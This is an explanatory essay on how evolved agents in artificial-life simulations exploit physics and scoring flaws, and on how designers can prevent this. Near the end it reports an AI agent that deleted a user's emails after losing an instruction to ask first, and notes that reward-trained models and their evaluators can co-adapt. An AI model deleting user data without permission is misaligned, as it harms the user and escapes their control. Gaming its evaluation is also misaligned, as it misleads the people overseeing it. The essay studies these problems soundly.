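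The possible repairs depend on whether the simulation has a goal. Sims could change what he measured without changing gravity. Once a population could sustain itself, Yaeger had no score to adjust, so he could only change a rule that applied to every organism in the world.

### Whether open-endedness adds risk

An open-ended search might seem more likely to find exploits than a search with a goal, because it tries more kinds of things and has no natural stopping point. If each independent candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the exploit, the chance that at least one does reaches 99 percent after about 460,000 candidates, and an open-ended run can continue far beyond that.

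The pressures on organisms also change during a run. In Tierra, hyperparasites could capture other programs' processors only because parasites had begun to call their neighbours' code. Ray could not have discovered this by testing his first program, however long he tested it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the starting conditions of an open-ended search can be so far removed from its results that predicting those results may be intractable. They also suggest that the indirect incentives in such a search may make its safety problems harder than those of a search with a direct goal.

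They leave open the possibility that such searches have predictable patterns at a higher level, and describe the evidence from biology, including tests of whether evolution would repeat itself, as mixed. PolyWorld offers some support, since joggers and cannibals evolved in more than one run. A designer could therefore learn which ways of life to expect, even without predicting individual organisms.

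There is also a good argument that open-endedness lowers the risk, because there is no single score to inflate. In MAP-Elites, a candidate with an absurdly high score replaces only the candidate in its own cell. Its offspring can spread to other cells only if their features differ, so the three-generation takeover can't happen in the same way. A search that keeps many kinds of candidates also pushes any one measurement less strongly toward the extremes where errors tend to be largest.

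This protection depends on the measure of diversity, which failed to exclude the near-copies in the Minecraft grid and the mislabelled programming puzzles. It is also weaker in worlds such as PolyWorld, where organisms that reproduce faster can displace the others. A way to get free energy can spread there, just as a way to inflate the score spreads in a directed search.

Open-endedness therefore probably makes exploits more likely to appear but, in searches that protect variety, less likely to take over. The second effect may matter more to someone who wants one working design, but someone who plans to build on everything in an archive could find a few scattered exploits harder to deal with than one at the top of a ranking. Researchers could measure both effects by planting a known flaw in a simulated world, running directed and open-ended searches there with equal numbers of evaluations,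 and recording how often each search found the flaw and how much of the final population used it.

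## Designing environments with fewer unintended optima

Researchers usually notice an exploit after it has come to dominate a run, and then repair that one flaw. They can also design the world's physics, tests and selection rules to allow fewer exploits from the start. Every known measure has gaps, and removing one unintended optimum can bring back another.

### Physics that does not keep adding energy

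Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy from the Euler method, which uses a limb's old velocity to calculate its new position. A small change prevents most of the gain. The program calculates the new velocity first, then uses that velocity to move the limb. For the weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v, frequency w and time step dt, one step becomes

v′ = v − w²x dt

x′ = x + v′ dt.

This is the semi-implicit Euler method. It doesn't keep the true energy exactly constant, but it does conserve a closely related quantity:

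Q = v² + w²x² − w²xv dt.

The first two terms add up to twice the true energy (per unit of mass). The last term is never larger than w dt/2 times their sum, so the true energy can only move up and down within a fixed band. Its highest possible value is

(1 + w dt/2) / (1 − w dt/2)

times its lowest. With w = 20 per second and dt = 0.01 seconds, that ratio is about 1.22. Under the original method, the same movement multiplied its energy by about 50 in one second and then kept gaining.

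The new method needs no extra computing, but it limits the energy only while w dt, the spring's angular frequency times the time step, is below 2. With this time step, a limb that twitched more than about 32 times a second would again gain energy without limit. The calculation also assumes an undisturbed spring, but an evolved creature keeps changing the forces in its joints and hitting the floor. A better integrator would not have stopped the soft robots' cells from sinking into the floor between steps.

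A program can cover more of these cases by tracking the creature's energy. It adds up the work the muscles do and ends the test if the creature's energy exceeds its starting energy plus that work, with a small allowance for rounding error. This check can catch free energy from sources that nobody predicted.

### Conserving matter

Matter can appear from nothing even in worlds without simulated forces. Lenia is a cellular automaton whose patterns often look like microscopic animals. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the program calculates a growth value from the surrounding cells, adds a small fraction of it to the cell's value, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Growth can be positive or negative, so a pattern can vanish or spread across the whole grid.

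*Flow-Lenia* (2022) introduced a version in which matter can only move. The program treats U as a map of attraction. If A is the total matter in a cell, the flow is

F = (1 − α)∇U − α∇A,

where ∇ gives the direction and steepness of the increase. The weight α is (A/β)², up to a maximum of 1, and β is a critical amount of matter. At half that amount, α is 0.25 and attraction dominates. At the full amount, matter only spreads towards emptier cells. The program moves each cell's contents along F and divides them among the cells where they land. The shares add up to one, so the total never changes.

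Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) ran the same 105 random sets of parameters in Lenia and in Flow-Lenia, which conserves mass. Most patterns in Flow-Lenia stayed compact, while most of those in Lenia died out or exploded across the grid. When the researchers then evolved patterns to move quickly in one direction, Lenia produced only exploding patterns, while Flow-Lenia produced compact creatures that travelled.

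An explosion could pass for movement if movement is measured by the centre of mass. Suppose a row has ten full cells, and growth fills another forty to their right. The centre of mass moves 20 cells, although nothing has travelled. If matter is conserved, the centre can move that far only if the matter does. A thin smear could still score well, so conservation doesn't guarantee a creature that holds together.

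Plantec and colleagues also let many kinds of creature share one grid and measured how much evolution occurred. One of their measures, evolutionary activity, rises at each step by the mass of each surviving kind. They compared the world that conserved mass with two others, one where creatures lost mass and had to eat, and one where the program regularly removed creatures and added new ones. Both variants had significantly higher activity, but their total mass was not constant. When the researchers divided activity by total mass, the world that conserved mass had the highest average. A researcher who selected worlds by the uncorrected measure could have been selecting for mass.

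This problem is likely to recur, because researchers often start with conservation and then add controlled exceptions. *MaCE* (2025), for example, proposes a mass-conserving rule that researchers can add to many existing cellular automata, but also suggests adding mass as food or creating places where mass enters and leaves.

The other evidence for conservation mostly concerns variety, not exploits. Simon Hickinbotham and Susan Stepney studied Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings of program instructions. In *Conservation of Matter Increases Evolutionary Activity* (2015), they report that activity peaked at a particular supply of instructions and fell when they provided more of certain scarce ones. Hoverd and Stepney's *Energy as a driver of diversity in open-ended evolution* found that adding an energy model to an existing simulation increased the diversity of its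 population.

A conservation rule would have prevented PolyWorld's newborns from receiving free energy, but it would not have stopped the Tierra program from reserving twice the memory it needed, because that program created no new resources.

*Conservation is not an ecology* describes a different gap in Substrate, a digital evolution project. Every energy and memory account balanced exactly, but the program had given each organism its own private supply of food, so the competition that the project set out to study did not exist. After the developer replaced the private supplies with a shared one, the accounts still balanced, and eight organisms competed for five packets of food per time step. Over 20 steps they captured 91 packets and missed 14 times.

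### Making unreliable features useless

Accurate simulation takes a lot of computation, and no designer can make every part of a simulation accurate. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi of the University of Sussex proposed a way to keep evolved controllers from relying on the inaccurate parts. The designer decides which features of the simulation a controller may rely on, and varies all the others at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on a randomly varied feature does well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore it.

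In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with different levels of noise. The real robot's behaviour matched the simulated behaviour best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the noise they had measured on the robot. Too much noise also makes a simulation unrealistic, and evolution can come to depend on that noise.

Varying a test discourages solutions that fit only one version of it. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too far and lose a little fitness. In one run, an organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end. This was an elegant solution, as Lehman and colleagues say, but it would presumably fail on a longer trail.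 A researcher who wanted organisms to follow trails in general could vary the length.

When the physics varies randomly between trials, the way a program combines the scores can decide whether the variation discourages exploits. Suppose a walking robot covers 2 metres in every trial. Another robot covers 10 metres by exploiting a flaw, but the random changes break the exploit in nine trials out of ten, leaving it with a distance of zero. Its average is 1 metre, so the walker wins. If the exploit covered 50 metres when it worked, the average would be 5 and the walker would lose. Scoring each robot by its worst trial would favour the walker in both cases, as long as there were enough trials for the exploit to fail at least once. But it would also reject a good design with one unusual weakness.

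Randomizing the physics doesn't help when an error is always in the same direction. If a program using the original Euler method chose a new time step between 0.002 and 0.01 seconds for every trial, a limb with w = 20 would still gain energy in all of them. Its energy would grow to between about 2.2 and 50 times its starting value in one second, so twitching would remain a good strategy.

### Testing on a robot or in a second simulator

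Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux used a few tests on a real robot to steer evolution in a simulator. Their transferability approach, published in full in 2013, starts from the idea that the best simulated solutions often exploit badly modelled physics. It therefore gives each candidate two scores, one for performance in simulation and one for how closely its behaviour on the real robot is predicted to match the simulation.

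The second score is an estimate, because testing every controller on a robot would take too long. The program tries a few controllers on the robot and measures how much each one's behaviour differs from its behaviour in simulation. It then predicts the difference for each untested controller from the results of tested controllers that behave similarly. Selection keeps a controller unless another is better on both scores.

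Suppose one gait covers 5 metres in simulation but has a predicted error of 4 metres, and another covers 2 metres with an error of 0.2 metres. Both survive, since neither beats the other on both scores. A gait that covers 1.5 metres with an error of 1 metre is eliminated, because the second gait goes farther with less error. The first gait, the exploit, stays in the population, but the researcher can see from its error that it's unlikely to work outside the simulation and choose the second gait.

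Koos and colleagues found good controllers for a wheeled robot and a four-legged one with only about ten physical tests each. The method can still miss an exploit that looks similar to a tested gait that doesn't exploit the simulator but relies on a different part of the physics. It also requires a physical counterpart to the simulated world, which Tierra and Minecraft do not have.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using a second, more accurate simulator as a stand-in for the real world. Their example is POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that must cross them. Researchers could change some of its physical constants, or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine, and see which agents still succeed. Ecoffet and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they note that it would not fully represent transfer to the real world.

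A simple second simulator is the original with a shorter time step. This greatly reduces the energy a twitching limb gains, so a swimmer that depended on that energy should slow down sharply, while one with slow, ordinary strokes should score nearly the same. But this comparison finds only errors that depend on the time step, and any two simulators can share a mistaken assumption. If the second simulator also helps to choose parents, evolution can adapt to the flaws of both, so it is more useful as a final check on candidates that were never selected for their scores in it.

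### Pass marks and hard limits

A minimal criterion lets every candidate that meets a basic requirement reproduce, regardless of how far it exceeds that requirement. Hughes and colleagues summarise four conditions that L. B. Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed for open-ended evolution. One is that individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, and another is that their evolution should create new ways to meet it.

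Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria in 2014. Its creatures have coloured bodies, and a creature can reproduce only after it finds a place whose colours match its own well enough. It then stays there and becomes part of the landscape, so its colours can make that place suitable for others. The matching rule was meant to sustain variety, but it also limits what a creature can gain from an exploit, because an extremely good match gives no advantage over an adequate one.

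A minimal criterion can still favour exploits that are easy to inherit. With a pass mark of 0.9 metres, the walking Robot B and the falling Robot D from the made-up example would both qualify. D's longer fall would no longer give it an advantage, but D could still take over if more of its offspring passed. If 90 percent of the fallers' offspring passed and only 30 percent of the walkers' did, the ratio of fallers to walkers would triple every generation and be 27 times as high after three.

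The timing of the requirement also matters. In Substrate, a newborn could take the place of a healthy organism and then die before it had fed. In two short runs without mutation, newborns that never fed made at least 144 of 338 such replacements. With evolution switched on, organisms might have benefited from offspring that took few resources to produce and soon died, but removed competitors. Requiring a newborn to feed before it could displace another organism would have prevented this.

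A hard limit rules out a solution however well it performs, while a penalty only lowers its score. If a lens design lost one point per metre of glass, a lens 20 metres thick would still win if its thickness improved the image by 30 points. A rule that rejects anything thicker than 10 centimetres would eliminate it. Evolution may then produce lenses 9.9 centimetres thick, so designs right at the limit must be acceptable. If nearly all random designs break the rule, the search may also have nothing to start from. Flow-Lenia avoids this problem because its update rule cannot produce a pattern that breaks conservation of mass.

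Combining several simple requirements can rule out unintended solutions, because a design that exploits one requirement may fail another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Bentley evolved tables by checking separately whether the top was flat, whether the table stood up under a load, and whether it was light enough to carry. A solid block satisfies the first two requirements but is too heavy. A thin sheet lying on the floor could satisfy all three, so a designer might also need to specify the height. Bentley's system produced several working designs, and people used one as a real table for nearly two decades.

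### Archives that reveal exploits and keep them

Quality diversity search can make exploits easier to notice because it stores many kinds of candidates that an ordinary search would discard. An archive can include cells that should stay empty. Its designers noticed the elbow-walking robot because it filled such a cell. The robot's gait was legitimate, but a physics error could have shown up in the same way.

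Researchers can also inspect a random sample. If 1 percent of the roughly 13,000 gaits in that robot's archive had been exploits, a sample of 300 would have included at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. But someone would have to recognise it as an exploit, and the exploits outside the sample would still be in the archive, where they could be selected as parents.

One way to contain exploits would be to sort candidates in the grid by unexplained energy. Candidates whose energy matched their muscles' work would go in one column and those with unexplained energy in another, so an exploit could not displace a legitimate candidate. The program could then stop choosing parents from the second column, at the risk of losing useful designs that were only a few mutations away from an exploit.

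Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test of this kind of control. A program using MAP-Elites would be given two lists of cells and would have to find high-scoring solutions for the first without ever discovering one for the second. In a simpler version, the program would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without testing any that crash the robot into a wall. Both are harder than deleting bad results afterwards, because the program has to predict what a candidate will do before running it.

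### Searching for the flaws first

A designer can use evolution to find flaws in a simulation before the main experiment begins. In a trial run, the score would reward something that should be impossible, such as energy that the muscles didn't supply, or a large difference between two simulators. Any candidate with a high score would point to an error. Robert Feldt's simulated aircraft brake exploited a numerical overflow, and Lehman and colleagues credit the experience with leading him to ideas about using evolution to test software, which later became part of search-based software engineering.

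A trial run finds only flaws that its score can detect. Rewarding free energy would not have exposed Krčah's falling poles, because gravity was a legitimate source of their energy. He found them by watching, but watching can't always reveal where a robot's energy comes from.

A suspicious result may also be correct. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals, and got solutions that seemed too short to work. His team expected a scoring error, so they tested the rules on every possible input and found that all the answers were right. The rules were short because they relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. Exhaustive testing is practical for small problems like this. A multiplexer with eight data inputs and three control inputs has only 2,048 possible input combinations, while a walking robot has far too many starting positions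 and movements to test.

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed tests and one-off patches are not enough for large AI models trained on rewards. They warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. Researchers who repeatedly repair a simulated world face a simpler version of this problem, because a revised score can reject the last exploit without improving in any other way. It helps to save every exploit they catch and rerun it under each new score.

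### Seven ways to score a jump

A jumping task shows why old exploits are worth keeping. The first two scores below are Krčah's, and the rest are possible successors. The six creatures are made up, but their sizes are close to those he reported where possible. All numbers are in centimetres.

- The jumper is 15 tall and lifts its whole body 7 off the floor.
- The tower is 30 tall and stands still.
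- The pole is 70 long, with a heavy head that puts its centre of gravity 60 above the floor. It turns over as it falls.
- The riser starts flat on the floor and stands up, which raises its centre of gravity from 2 to 20.
- The bouncer starts with its centre of gravity at 50, collapses and rebounds. It leaves the floor with its centre at 10 and reaches 30.
- The collider is 15 tall, and an error in the collision code throws it 200 into the air.

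| Score | Jumper | Tower | Pole | Riser | Bouncer | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greatest height of the centre of gravity | 14.5 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 207.5 |
| 2. Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 7 | 0 | 70 | up to 40 | 20 | 200 |
| 3. Greatest height of the body's lowest point | 7 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 4. Rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height | 7 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 200 |
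| 5. Rise of the centre of gravity after leaving the floor | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 6. Rise above the starting height or the take-off height, whichever is higher | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 7. Score 6 with an energy account | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejected |

Score 3 doesn't reward a creature for standing on its head, because its lowest point is on the floor. But a pole that swings its foot up quickly can have its whole body level and 25 centimetres above the floor while its head is still falling. The program would count this as a jump, although the pole's centre of gravity has only gone down.

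Score 4 removes that advantage but still gives one to the riser, which never leaves the floor. Score 5 excludes the riser but readmits the bouncer, which score 4 had excluded. A researcher who tested score 5 only on the riser would have missed this. Score 6 combines the two starting points, so neither standing up nor falling can count as a jump.

The collider ranks first under each of the first six scores because it actually rises 2 metres in the simulated world. An energy account rules it out, because lifting a body 2 metres takes about 28 times as much energy as lifting it 7 centimetres, and the collider's muscles did not supply that energy.

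Score 7 still lets a creature gain as much energy as its allowance for rounding permits. If the program accepted an error of 4 percent on each bounce, a creature that bounced 20 times could more than double its energy. The program should therefore track energy over the whole test instead of starting again after each bounce. The designer should also rerun the best jumpers with a shorter time step and watch them.

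Scores 4 to 7 also give no credit for the extra foot height a creature gains by pulling up its legs as it leaps over a hurdle, though a designer might want to reward this. If the goal is to clear obstacles, the best test would include an obstacle.

### Whether control costs creativity

Each of these limits rules out some solutions that evolution could have found. A rule that kept robots upright would have prevented some falls but also excluded the elbow-walking gait. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this tension between control and creativity the central safety question for open-ended search, and don't claim to know whether it can be resolved.

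The evidence comes from comparisons with biology and society. People bred tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that selection can reshape what an open-ended process has already produced. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. These examples show that interventions can succeed or do harm. A designer can't use them to estimate how much variety a particular rule would remove from a simulated world.

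Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic about building open-ended AI, which they consider essential for superhuman intelligence, but they do not claim to know how to guide it safely. They consider it an unsolved problem to direct such a system towards any objective while keeping it open-ended, and want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together. They also argue that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand what it produces, because they can no longer learn from it.

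That argument follows from their definition and gives designers a reason to care about understanding, but it offers little protection by itself. A system that no longer met the definition could keep running, and an invention can be dangerous even when people understand it well.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They define the risk of a future product A, as an observer estimates it at time t, as

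R(A) = E[h(A) | M],

where h is the harm A does and M is everything the observer has learned by time t. A product is acceptable if R is below some threshold. Their concern is that a system may produce acceptable things for a while and then something above the threshold. Since open-ended systems always produce something less predictable later, they argue, a single safety test can't cover what comes next.

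Unpredictable products don't always mean unpredictable harm, because a designer can sometimes guarantee the property that matters without predicting anything else. Flow-Lenia, for example, conserves mass, so we know exactly how much matter there will be after 500,000 steps even though we can't predict which creatures will appear. This kind of guarantee is much harder for an AI agent that can send messages or change files, because no simple quantity like total mass captures the harm it might do.

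Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty always makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent system that reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. They also describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first.

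These incidents are good evidence that safety can fall behind when a system grows quickly, but they don't show that it must. The deleted emails also came from a forgotten instruction, not from a search for novelty. Flow-Lenia is a small counterexample to the strict claim, because conserving mass excluded exploding patterns and made interesting creatures easier to find. Most of what it excluded was of little use. A constraint is likely to do more harm when it excludes good solutions along with bad ones, as a ban on walking upside down does.

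The practical disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues write that the risks must be addressed before further development, but later say they do not want to constrain development broadly. They accept more freedom in art and games, and want tighter limits in areas such as robotics and medicine. Ecoffet and colleagues would probably agree that the stakes should matter, since they recommend studying control in low-stakes systems first.

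They also propose an experiment that could provide numerical evidence on the dispute. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, then copy its state into many separate runs with different random seeds and measure how far the results diverge. Adding a new constraint to half of the copies would show what it prevented and what was lost by adding it. The comparison would be most informative for a constraint that researchers can state exactly, such as conservation, and least informative for a rule whose purpose they can judge only by looking at the results.
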